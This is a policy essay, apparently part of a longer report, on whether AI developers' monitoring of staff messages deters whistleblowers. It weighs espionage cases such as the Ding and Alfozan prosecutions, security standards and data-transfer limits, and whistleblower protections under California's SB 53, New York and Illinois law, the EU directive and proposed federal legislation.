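Determined whistleblowers speak whatever the risk. In the model, monitoring can't affect them because their V exceeds r × L. Kokotajlo is the obvious example. Monitoring has plainly not silenced staff in general either, since open dissent is common at AI companies. Jasmine Wang, one of the three fired researchers, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow frontier AI development, and she guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

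Signing a petition, however, reveals nothing confidential, and people who give their names have already accepted that the company will identify them. AIWI counts six named cases of insiders speaking up and 16 anonymous ones, and says that anonymous reporting through journalists now far outpaces public disclosure. The anonymous sources rely on a low chance of being identified, and leak attribution is aimed at identifying them. The tally can't show whether monitoring has deterred others, because it leaves out everyone who decided against speaking.

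The argument depends on what employees believe, so a strong objection is that staff already assumed the company could see their work accounts. If they did, news of a language model should barely change their estimate of p. Hindustan Times reported that some of the fired researchers had been using disappearing messages on Signal, which suggests that careful people had already moved sensitive conversations off company systems. But knowing that a company could read a message is different from expecting that it will. Until recently nobody had time to read everything, so a remark in a busy channel was fairly safe in practice. Any new deterrent effect is therefore likely to fall mainly on people who still speak freely at work, and who may not yet think they have anything to report.

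West concedes that a person can also report from outside company systems, but replies that copying the documents would still leave a trace. Personal phones may not stay private either, as the fired researchers found. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI told him that he had breached trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". His case is better evidence that private channels can fail than that AI is the reason they fail.

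An employee could still describe a danger from memory, on a phone the company doesn't monitor. People at an earlier stage can use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without naming their employer or sharing anything confidential. But a regulator who receives a warning without documents has to rely on the caller's account, and the caller may be unsure of it.

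## The view that monitoring is needed to stop theft and leaks

Defenders of monitoring argue that one person stealing a developer's documents can do so much damage that the company has to look for thieves, even if honest staff dislike it. Prosecutors have proved in court that such theft happens, but there is much less evidence that reading staff messages is a good way to deal with it.

### The espionage argument

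A frontier model costs a lot to train, but its weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying for the training. A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards, so people who worry about dangerous AI also have a reason to want the weights secured. The developer can't recall a stolen copy. Training methods are even easier to take, since a researcher might be able to explain the most valuable ones in an hour's conversation.

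Employees already have passwords, badges and ordinary reasons to ask questions, so a foreign state may find it easier to recruit one than to hack the company. Outsiders can also look like employees if they take over staff accounts. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems, according to a Reuters article carried by NDTV. To spot an intruder like that, a security team will often have to watch what staff accounts do.

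In the best-proven insider theft, a jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that prosecutors dated the first uploads to May 2022 in the indictment. They also alleged that he copied the material into Apple's Notes app and converted the notes to PDFs to avoid detection, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google questioned him only in December 2023, after he had moved another batch of files to a personal account.

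Google's controls therefore missed him for about a year and a half, which is a good argument for better monitoring. But a file transfer triggered the alert that exposed him, apparently without anyone reading his messages.

### The Alfozan case

The case that most directly concerns a frontier developer's staff is still before the courts. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national with permanent US residence, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, though they say further charges are possible.

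On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. The room had no camera at the time, but nearby cameras had filmed Alfozan, the employee later arrested, close to the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identification and a similar recorder.

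Prosecutors allege that he used OpenAI's own software to prepare, asking a productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met outside partners. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also attribute to him prompts about building and encrypting a recorder that were entered in a chatbot account associated with his wife.

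Prosecutors added to the allegations in a filing of 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which involved what "may be trade secrets". He appeared to have uploaded some to Dropbox, and his phone held a photograph of a confidential partnership document.

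His motive is in dispute. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They say he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

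A magistrate judge first held him without bail, then released him in late November on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

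OpenAI has presented the case as an example of AI helping with security. It said its models helped identify the employee who had planted the recorder, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). But the models did this after staff had found the device. If the prosecutors are right about the September recordings, the employee had been taping colleagues for weeks before anyone noticed.

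His alleged questions to the internal AI tool are the best evidence for monitoring content. An ordinary log might show only that he had used the tool, as engineers do all day. The text of the questions would show an interest in who was going to meet Saudi ministers. Even that interest could have looked innocent before anyone found a recorder, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it had noticed the questions by then.

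### The staff who asked for tighter security

Some former employees were not surprised that somebody had managed to plant a recorder. Five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices, cited in NDTV's article, said that staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took these to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about their concerns.

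They mainly complained that too many people could see too much, because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Much of the company's research documentation was on Slack and on GitHub, a site for storing code. Three of them added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models.

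An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in its security. The company said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work in August 2026.

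The five are anonymous, and people tend to remember their warnings more clearly once something has gone wrong. Still, the reply Reuters printed did not deny that staff had given the warnings, and Hacktron's researchers did get into the shared repository. Leopold Aschenbrenner also warned in writing that China could infiltrate OpenAI, in a security memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members in 2023, after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

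These employees were whistleblowers who wanted tighter controls on staff as a remedy, so not all safety-minded employees see security measures as a threat.

As far as the article shows, these employees wanted limits on who could open code and documents, and better-tested tools. OpenAI could have provided both without reading anyone's messages. The public knows about their warnings only because people spoke to Reuters anonymously. Tracing those people would have protected the company from embarrassment without making it any safer from spies.

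### What security standards ask for

Outside experts have long advised developers to plan for dishonest insiders. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, each defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer should probably be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
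| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people with access and set up programmes against insider threats. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, used RAND's security levels to indicate how well the company should protect particular models.

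Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, introduced in May 2025, included two-person approval for access to model weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Shortly before introducing these protections, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to systems that process the weights. These insiders are the people best placed to steal a model, and Anthropic's newer "eyes on everything" goal is one way to cover them.

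Two-person approval and limits on data transfer do not require a company to read staff messages, though an insider threat programme might, depending on how the company runs it. A developer can therefore follow much of this advice and still have to decide whether to search staff messages.

### The openness argument

Supporters of monitoring can also argue that it helps whistleblowers. Researchers do better work when they can see what colleagues are doing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of the open culture of academic science. If a company can't find out who leaks, it may protect itself by telling fewer people, which would leave fewer people able to notice a danger. A company confident of catching leakers could leave more documents open to all staff.

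The table illustrates how much this might matter, using the previous section's decision model, in which nine in ten employees would speak up without monitoring and four in ten with it. It gives the chance that at least one person speaks up when a test result reveals a danger, assuming each person who can see the result has a 10% chance of realising what it means.

| People who can see the result | No monitoring | Monitoring |
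|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94% | 71% |
| 5 | 38% | 18% |

The strongest form of the openness argument is that a company that monitors its staff but shares the result with 30 people is almost twice as likely to produce a warning as one that doesn't monitor and shares it with five.

However, the five people who kept access would probably be those closest to the work. If they are three times as likely as the others to recognise the danger, the chance of a warning is about 81% at the open company and 79% at the restrictive one, so the open company's advantage almost disappears.

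A more serious problem is that companies can monitor staff and restrict access at the same time, which gives the worst figure in the table. OpenAI reportedly has a tool for finding leakers and has also restricted access to sensitive work. RAND recommended both giving fewer people access and increasing monitoring. OpenAI might have restricted access even more without its tool, but no public evidence shows that any developer has opened up its documents because it became better at catching leakers.

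Monitoring may not be enough to let a company keep its most valuable secrets open to staff, because tracing a leak afterwards mainly deters people who expect to stay. Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing within a week of Google questioning him. Alfozan was arrested three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, which his lawyer says he had booked in advance. A spy who plans to leave the country has less to fear from being identified a month later, so a sensible company will restrict access to its model weights however good it is at finding leakers. Monitoring might more plausibly let it keep things like product plans and the minutes of staff meetings open, since the people who leak those usually want to keep their jobs.

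### What reading messages adds to access limits and logs

Stealing a model's weights requires moving a lot of data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If a company limited each employee to sending out ten gigabytes a day, one employee would need 100 days to copy it. A one-megabyte report to a regulator about a skipped test would be far below the limit. A company can therefore do a lot to prevent weight theft by measuring and limiting how much data employees send, which reveals almost nothing about what they say.

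Training methods are harder to protect by counting bytes, because a page of notes on a new technique is about as large as a memo about a skipped test. Reading the content helps, because a language model may be able to tell which document describes a technique and which describes a danger. The model will struggle when a document does both. For example, a researcher who thinks a training method makes models deceptive may have to describe the method to explain why.

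A company could also have software compare only the files that leave its systems with documents it wants to keep secret. This might have caught Ding's PDFs, because converting a document to another format doesn't change its content. The software would still flag an employee who sent internal documents to a regulator, but it wouldn't check the drafts and questions to colleagues that come before a report.

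Searching staff conversations is most useful against spies if they discuss their plans at work. Some may be careless enough to do so, and Alfozan's alleged questions to an OpenAI tool suggest that people who hide some things don't always hide others. But his alleged contacts with the Saudi royal were on WhatsApp, and the prompts about the recorder went through an account linked to his wife. Spies have good reason to expect surveillance, while an honest employee with a concern may not think about it. A search of company chat could therefore turn up far more honest employees with concerns than spies.

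An archive built for such searches would also attract spies. In late October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic described the exposed data as including business contact information and basic account records. The threat can also come from insiders. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask people criticising them on the platform. A developer that kept a searchable record of which employees had objected to what would have to prevent the people with access from misusing it.

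## The view that law can protect whistleblowers who are monitored

A whistleblower needs anonymity less if her employer can't get away with punishing her. On this view, a company could read every message its staff send with little harm to safety reporting, as long as the law forbids retaliation and gives staff a lawful place to report. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to write such protections for AI staff. Anthropic has also called for a federal law that would stop developers from punishing employees who report breaches of their safety frameworks. Neither was writing about monitoring, but the argument also applies to it.

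In the decision model used earlier, an employee speaks if V > p × r × L. Law does not change p, the chance that the company identifies her. It can lower r, the chance of retaliation, by making retaliation expensive, and it can lower L, her loss, by compensating her. The employee in the example valued speaking up at $250,000 and went silent when monitoring raised p to 40%. She would speak despite the monitoring if the law cut r from 50% to below about 31%, or if she expected to recover more than 37.5% of her $2 million loss on average. A 60% chance of recovering three-quarters of the loss would be enough, but a 40% chance would not.

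Whether an existing law can protect monitored whistleblowers depends on whom it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report and what they get if they win their case.

### California's SB 53

The main US law on the subject is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law, so it evidently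 expects to be covered.

SB 53 helps ordinary employees mainly by adding to the violations they can report under an older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. That section protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a researcher's company skipped a test that only its own framework required. If she works in California for a large frontier developer, the company has probably broken the law, and she can report it to a state agency with legal protection.

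Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court may have to decide how broadly this definition applies. A narrow reading would cover only the few safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. A broad reading would include anyone working on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. The engineers who run a leak-finding tool would then have clearer protection than a product engineer who comes across an alarming test result.

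California's law does not protect contractors who blow the whistle. A Legislature analysis lists their removal among the changes made to the bill. The Institute for Law & AI considers the lack of protection a serious gap, because developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". That is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

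- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

A model whose bad medical advice seemed likely to kill 200 patients in different hospitals over a year would not qualify, because the deaths would not result from a single incident or happen in any of these ways. A huge cyberattack that a human had ordered would not qualify either. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will itself deter people, since an employee can seldom calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. She needs that estimate to know whether the law protects her.

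A covered employee may take her warning to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that developers must report incidents to. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told that office about a violation of law, but it might not protect one who told it about a danger that broke no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, even the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

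Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it. The law does not forbid the company from trying to identify who sent a report. The Institute for Law & AI has pointed out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to have a retaliation claim under SB 53. An employee who reported an honest hunch might therefore have no claim if the company identified and dismissed her.

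The California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public records requests and told the Attorney General to omit from the office's annual summaries anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. It included no equivalent rule for employers' logs and messages.

The remedies are stronger than the coverage. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues. Fines are a much weaker remedy, at no more than $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, while a large developer that fails to publish a required safety document can owe up to $1 million.

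### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not protect whistleblowers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that settled the act's final form, contains rules on safety frameworks and incident reports but none on retaliation. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

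Staff in New York are still better protected than most, because the RAISE Act leaves other laws in place. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, as published by the New York State Senate, protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to be on a list of disasters or threaten a minimum number of deaths. The section also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022).

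Under Section 740, an employee must generally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. There are exceptions, for example if the danger is imminent and serious or if she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. An employee who follows the general rule identifies herself to her employer before she contacts a regulator. If an inquiry begins a month later, the company can guess who prompted it without any AI monitoring.

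Illinois' SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its section on staff closely follows California's, with the same "covered employee" category and anonymous channel. It adds the state agency that receives incident reports to the list of recipients, but leaves out California's provisions on legal fees, court orders and the burden of proof. It also creates no private right to sue, so an employee who suffered retaliation would need to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

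That general law is the broadest of the three states' protections. It covers employees who in good faith tell a government agency or a superior about a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger". Illinois, like New York, therefore protects more than reports of legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues described New York as the exception.

SB 315 then added to the general law a clause that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing a violation of the new AI act in good faith. The clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect an engineer who told a newspaper that her company had broken its safety framework. A court might instead conclude that legislators meant to protect only disclosures to the officials and superiors named in the law's main clauses. No court has ruled on this because the clause is not yet in force.

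Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, so most of the people who could use the New York and Illinois laws work in other industries. An employee in California cannot choose to be covered by another state's more generous statute.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office's tool

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this protection to reports of breaches of its own rules from 2 August 2026. The Directive covers contractors, former staff, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this protection of relatives with SB 53's approach, noting that in the San Francisco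 area both members of a couple often work in AI.

The Directive covers a report about a danger only if the report concerns a breach. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who sees her company ignoring a serious danger will often be seeing a breach too. She can report to the company or go straight to an authority. If she suffers afterwards, the law presumes that the employer retaliated unless the employer proves otherwise.

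Two of the Directive's rules are relevant to monitoring. The people who handle a report may not reveal the reporter's identity, or anything from which someone could deduce it, without her consent. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. The second rule would help an employee whose company had an alert showing that she copied a file. Neither rule expressly stops an employer from searching its own logs to identify her, though a court might treat such a search as an attempt to hinder reporting, which member states must penalise.

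The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it in any official EU language, and can report and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. An employer that tracks browsing on work laptops could still identify staff who use the tool on those laptops.

An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but the Directive operates through the laws of EU member states. If her employer dismissed her, she would probably have to rely on Californian law. California's SB 53 lists the state Attorney General and federal authorities as recipients of reports, but no foreign authorities.

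### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to give AI staff their own federal whistleblower law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law on AI, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, or security weaknesses that might let somebody steal AI technology. The last category could also protect staff who think their company does too little about spies, as some at OpenAI did.

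The bill's standard is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have been protected on similar terms for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. An employee who believed a model would probably cause a dozen deaths could therefore report it under the federal standard, but not as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

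The bill also protects reports made inside a company and bars agreements that force workers to take future disputes to private arbitration. Transformer reported that Meta enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. The bill would not pay rewards to whistleblowers. As its supporters describe it, the bill punishes retaliation but does not restrict monitoring or attempts to identify a whistleblower.

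In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as a must-pass bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added cover for contractors, whereas Legal 500 describes that cover as part of the original bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass that bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that a single objection can stop. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

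### SEC Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the Commission's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers' 2024 complaint to the Commission about OpenAI's agreements concerned this rule.

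The Commission does not have to show that a company silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The Commission did not know of any employee the statement had stopped from reporting.

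A January 2017 case is closer to leak attribution. HomeStreet, a bank holding company in Seattle, received an inquiry from the Commission, assumed that a whistleblower had prompted it and tried to identify them. It suggested to one suspect that it might refuse to pay their legal costs. HomeStreet paid $500,000 to settle charges over both this conduct and its accounting. The settlement suggests that a frontier developer could break the rule by using a language model to try to identify someone who had gone to the Commission.

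But the rule protects only communication with the Commission about securities law. It could apply if a developer lied to its investors about safety, since private companies sell securities too. It would not apply to a developer's search for an employee who had told California's Attorney General that a model could help someone make a pathogen. None of the AI statutes similarly bans "any action" to impede reports. SB 53 bans retaliation for disclosures, as well as rules, policies and contracts that prevent them.

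### Who receives reports inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies can promise more than the law requires, as OpenAI does in the policy described earlier. But in December 2025 Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit.

Suppose a researcher reports that managers hid a failed test. The lawyers who read her report learn that the company may face a penalty, which it is their job to limit. They may also advise on leak investigations and dismissals, and if her report later appears in a newspaper, they would already have her complaint on file. The company might then claim that its records of the matter are confidential between lawyer and client, which would make it harder for her to prove what happened. But lawyers are also the people most likely to warn a manager that firing her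 would be illegal.

OpenAI revised the policy a month after Transformer's criticism, and its compliance team may pass safety concerns to a board committee. That only partly solves the problem, because the compliance team still decides what to pass on. SB 53 should help more, because it requires large developers to share reports with their directors every quarter.

Anthropic chose a different recipient, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of the company's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously notify this officer if they thought the company was breaking the policy. Reports about the officer could go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. An executive who runs the safety policy should understand a technical complaint better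 than a lawyer would, but the complaint may well be that the executive's own work has failed.

Staff have little way of knowing how these channels work in practice. Koch wants companies to publish how many people use them and what happens next, and told Transformer that OpenAI had not agreed to do so. If a company reported that 30 people had used its channel last year and that 29 still worked there, an employee could begin to estimate r. Without such figures, she has to rely on rumours about colleagues who left.

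A company can also change its own policy. In California, however, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, so a promise about staff reporting would probably bind the company if it appeared there. It might not if it appeared only in a staff handbook.

### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

Companies almost never say that they are firing someone for whistleblowing, so SB 53 splits the burden of proof. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it need not be the main reason. The company then has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons, and it must do so by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than more likely than not.

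Monitoring can help a whistleblower meet her part of the legal test. A company can't retaliate for a report unless it knows or suspects who made it, and an automated search may leave a dated record. If someone searched her messages the morning after the Attorney General's letter arrived, that would be strong evidence that the company suspected her. But she would have to obtain the record first, which could take a long lawsuit.

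Monitoring can also help the company. Suppose 300 of a developer's 5,000 staff have discussed work on private messaging apps, against its rules. The developer suspects one researcher of reporting it to the Attorney General, searches only her records, finds that she is among the 300 and fires her for breaking the rules. It says, perhaps truthfully, that it would fire anyone it caught. The company may win if a court considers only how it treats people it catches, but it will probably lose if the court asks whether it would have caught her had she never made a report, because it never looked for the other 299. SB 53's wording favours the employee, since the company must show that it would have dismissed her even without her report.

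A developer that constantly searched everyone's records could answer this objection much more easily. It could say that the system had flagged her along with the others, and that her report had nothing to do with it. She would then have to show that the developer treated her more harshly than the others. If it had dismissed 2 of the 300 and both had raised safety concerns, she would have a good argument. If it had dismissed 40 for a mixture of reasons, she might struggle, even if her own dismissal was retaliation. Blanket monitoring may therefore weaken a whistleblower's case more than a search aimed at her.

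The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could face a version of this problem, since the company says it fired them for mishandling information. They would also need to show that they had made a report that a statute protects.

An employee who wins her case may not recover everything she lost. Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, which sets out employees' rights under section 1102.5, mentions getting the job back and recovering lost wages. But much of what an AI researcher stands to lose is unvested equity, and it isn't certain how much of that a court would award. A court order under SB 53 could keep her in her job while her case is pending, but it wouldn't stop the company from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her claim, or colleagues from leaving her out of meetings.

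### Reports to journalists and outside evaluators

Even if retaliation were easy to prove, the law would protect only reports to certain people. The table shows how these laws would apply to an engineer outside the safety team at a large frontier developer, as if the New York and Illinois laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027 were already in force.

| What she does | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
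|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a regulator that the company broke its safety framework | Protected | Protected, usually only if she tried a supervisor first | Protected | Protected if it also breached the AI Act |
| Tells a regulator about a lawful practice that could kill 20 people | Not protected | Protected, on the same condition | Protected | Not protected |
| Tells a reporter that the company broke its framework | Not protected | Not protected | Possibly protected | Protected in limited circumstances |
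| Tells an outside evaluator the same thing | Not protected | Not protected | Possibly protected | Probably not protected |

One reason for leaving reporters out is that executives reasonably fear staff releasing trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, as Transformer observed, and an official can examine a secret without publishing it. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover telling a newspaper, and it doesn't stop an employer from firing the person.

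But officials may be unable to do much with a warning. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks that involve no violation of law. Press coverage has sometimes brought change faster. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements within a week of Vox's first story about them, before any regulator had acted.

Evaluators are a stranger omission, because lawmakers rely on them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and Illinois requires independent audits. Yet California does not protect an employee who tells an evaluator that the company gave it misleading test results. SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation either, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so a developer could stop working with one that passed on an employee's warning. An employee who told a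 government evaluator might be protected, since that evaluator could count as a "federal authority".

Unusually, Illinois's general whistleblower law protects disclosures to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer, which could describe many evaluators. But the supervisor has to make the employer aware of the disclosure, so an employee who wanted the evaluator to keep her name out of it might lose the protection.

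Law mostly cannot replace anonymity for disclosures to journalists. A journalist's source in California has no statutory protection if the company identifies her, so she depends almost entirely on a low probability of being identified. OpenAI's reported tool is aimed at such sources.

### Whether federal pre-emption would remove state protections

Congress could also override the state laws. According to Wiblin, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. This would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, he says. He does not say whether the bill would also have cancelled those laws' whistleblower clauses, and whistleblower protection is not among the state powers he lists.

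These protections could still lose much of their use. SB 53 protects reports that a developer has violated the state's transparency rules. If federal law cancelled those rules, there would be no such violation to report under either SB 53 or section 1102.5. The researcher with the skipped test would be in the same legal position as in 2025. The Illinois clause that names no recipient would also have little left to cover, since it applies only to violations of the new AI act.

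SB 53's separate protection for warnings about catastrophic danger doesn't depend on the transparency rules, and under SB 53 losing one part of the law does not invalidate the rest. The protection would therefore probably survive if Congress cancelled only the transparency rules. The general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois are not specific to AI, so a bill aimed at state AI rules would be unlikely to affect their protection for reports of a "substantial and specific" danger.

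A federal law that imposed its own duties could make up for part of the loss. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state law, so a California employee could report a breach of a federal safety requirement and still be protected. Congress might also add whistleblower protections directly. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes some, as did Anthropic's earlier proposal for a federal framework. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's promised changes to its draft bill would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, which shut a model down.

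## Objections to a developer turning its own models on its employees

Employers in many industries now use language models to monitor staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, includes several examples. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026) quotes one, a supervisor who started each day with an AI report on the speed and error rate of everyone in his 12-person team. An executive worried about a "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. *Working with AI* found that automation imposed from above could raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance from experts, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says leaders pushing AI can make workers feel watched*.

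Anthropic did not choose the companies at random and left out any that had given up on Claude. The monitoring the companies described measured productivity, so the study is only indirect evidence about whistleblowers. But it suggests that people adapt when AI reads their work. One engineering executive said that staff now want their work to be legible to the agents their managers use.

Much of the case against monitoring at AI developers also applies to a bank or a hospital. Tech Trenches pointed out in *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) that administrators at any company can add Claude to a Slack channel, where it reads the channel's history, and that the people who wrote the messages cannot opt out.

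A company that buys its model has to accept the supplier's terms. According to Heil, Anthropic requires customers who monitor employees to tell those employees about the monitoring. A developer using its own model has no supplier to impose such terms. Its staff are also unusual, since many of them study the model for a living and most probably ask it for help every day.

### Critics of a model, judged by that model

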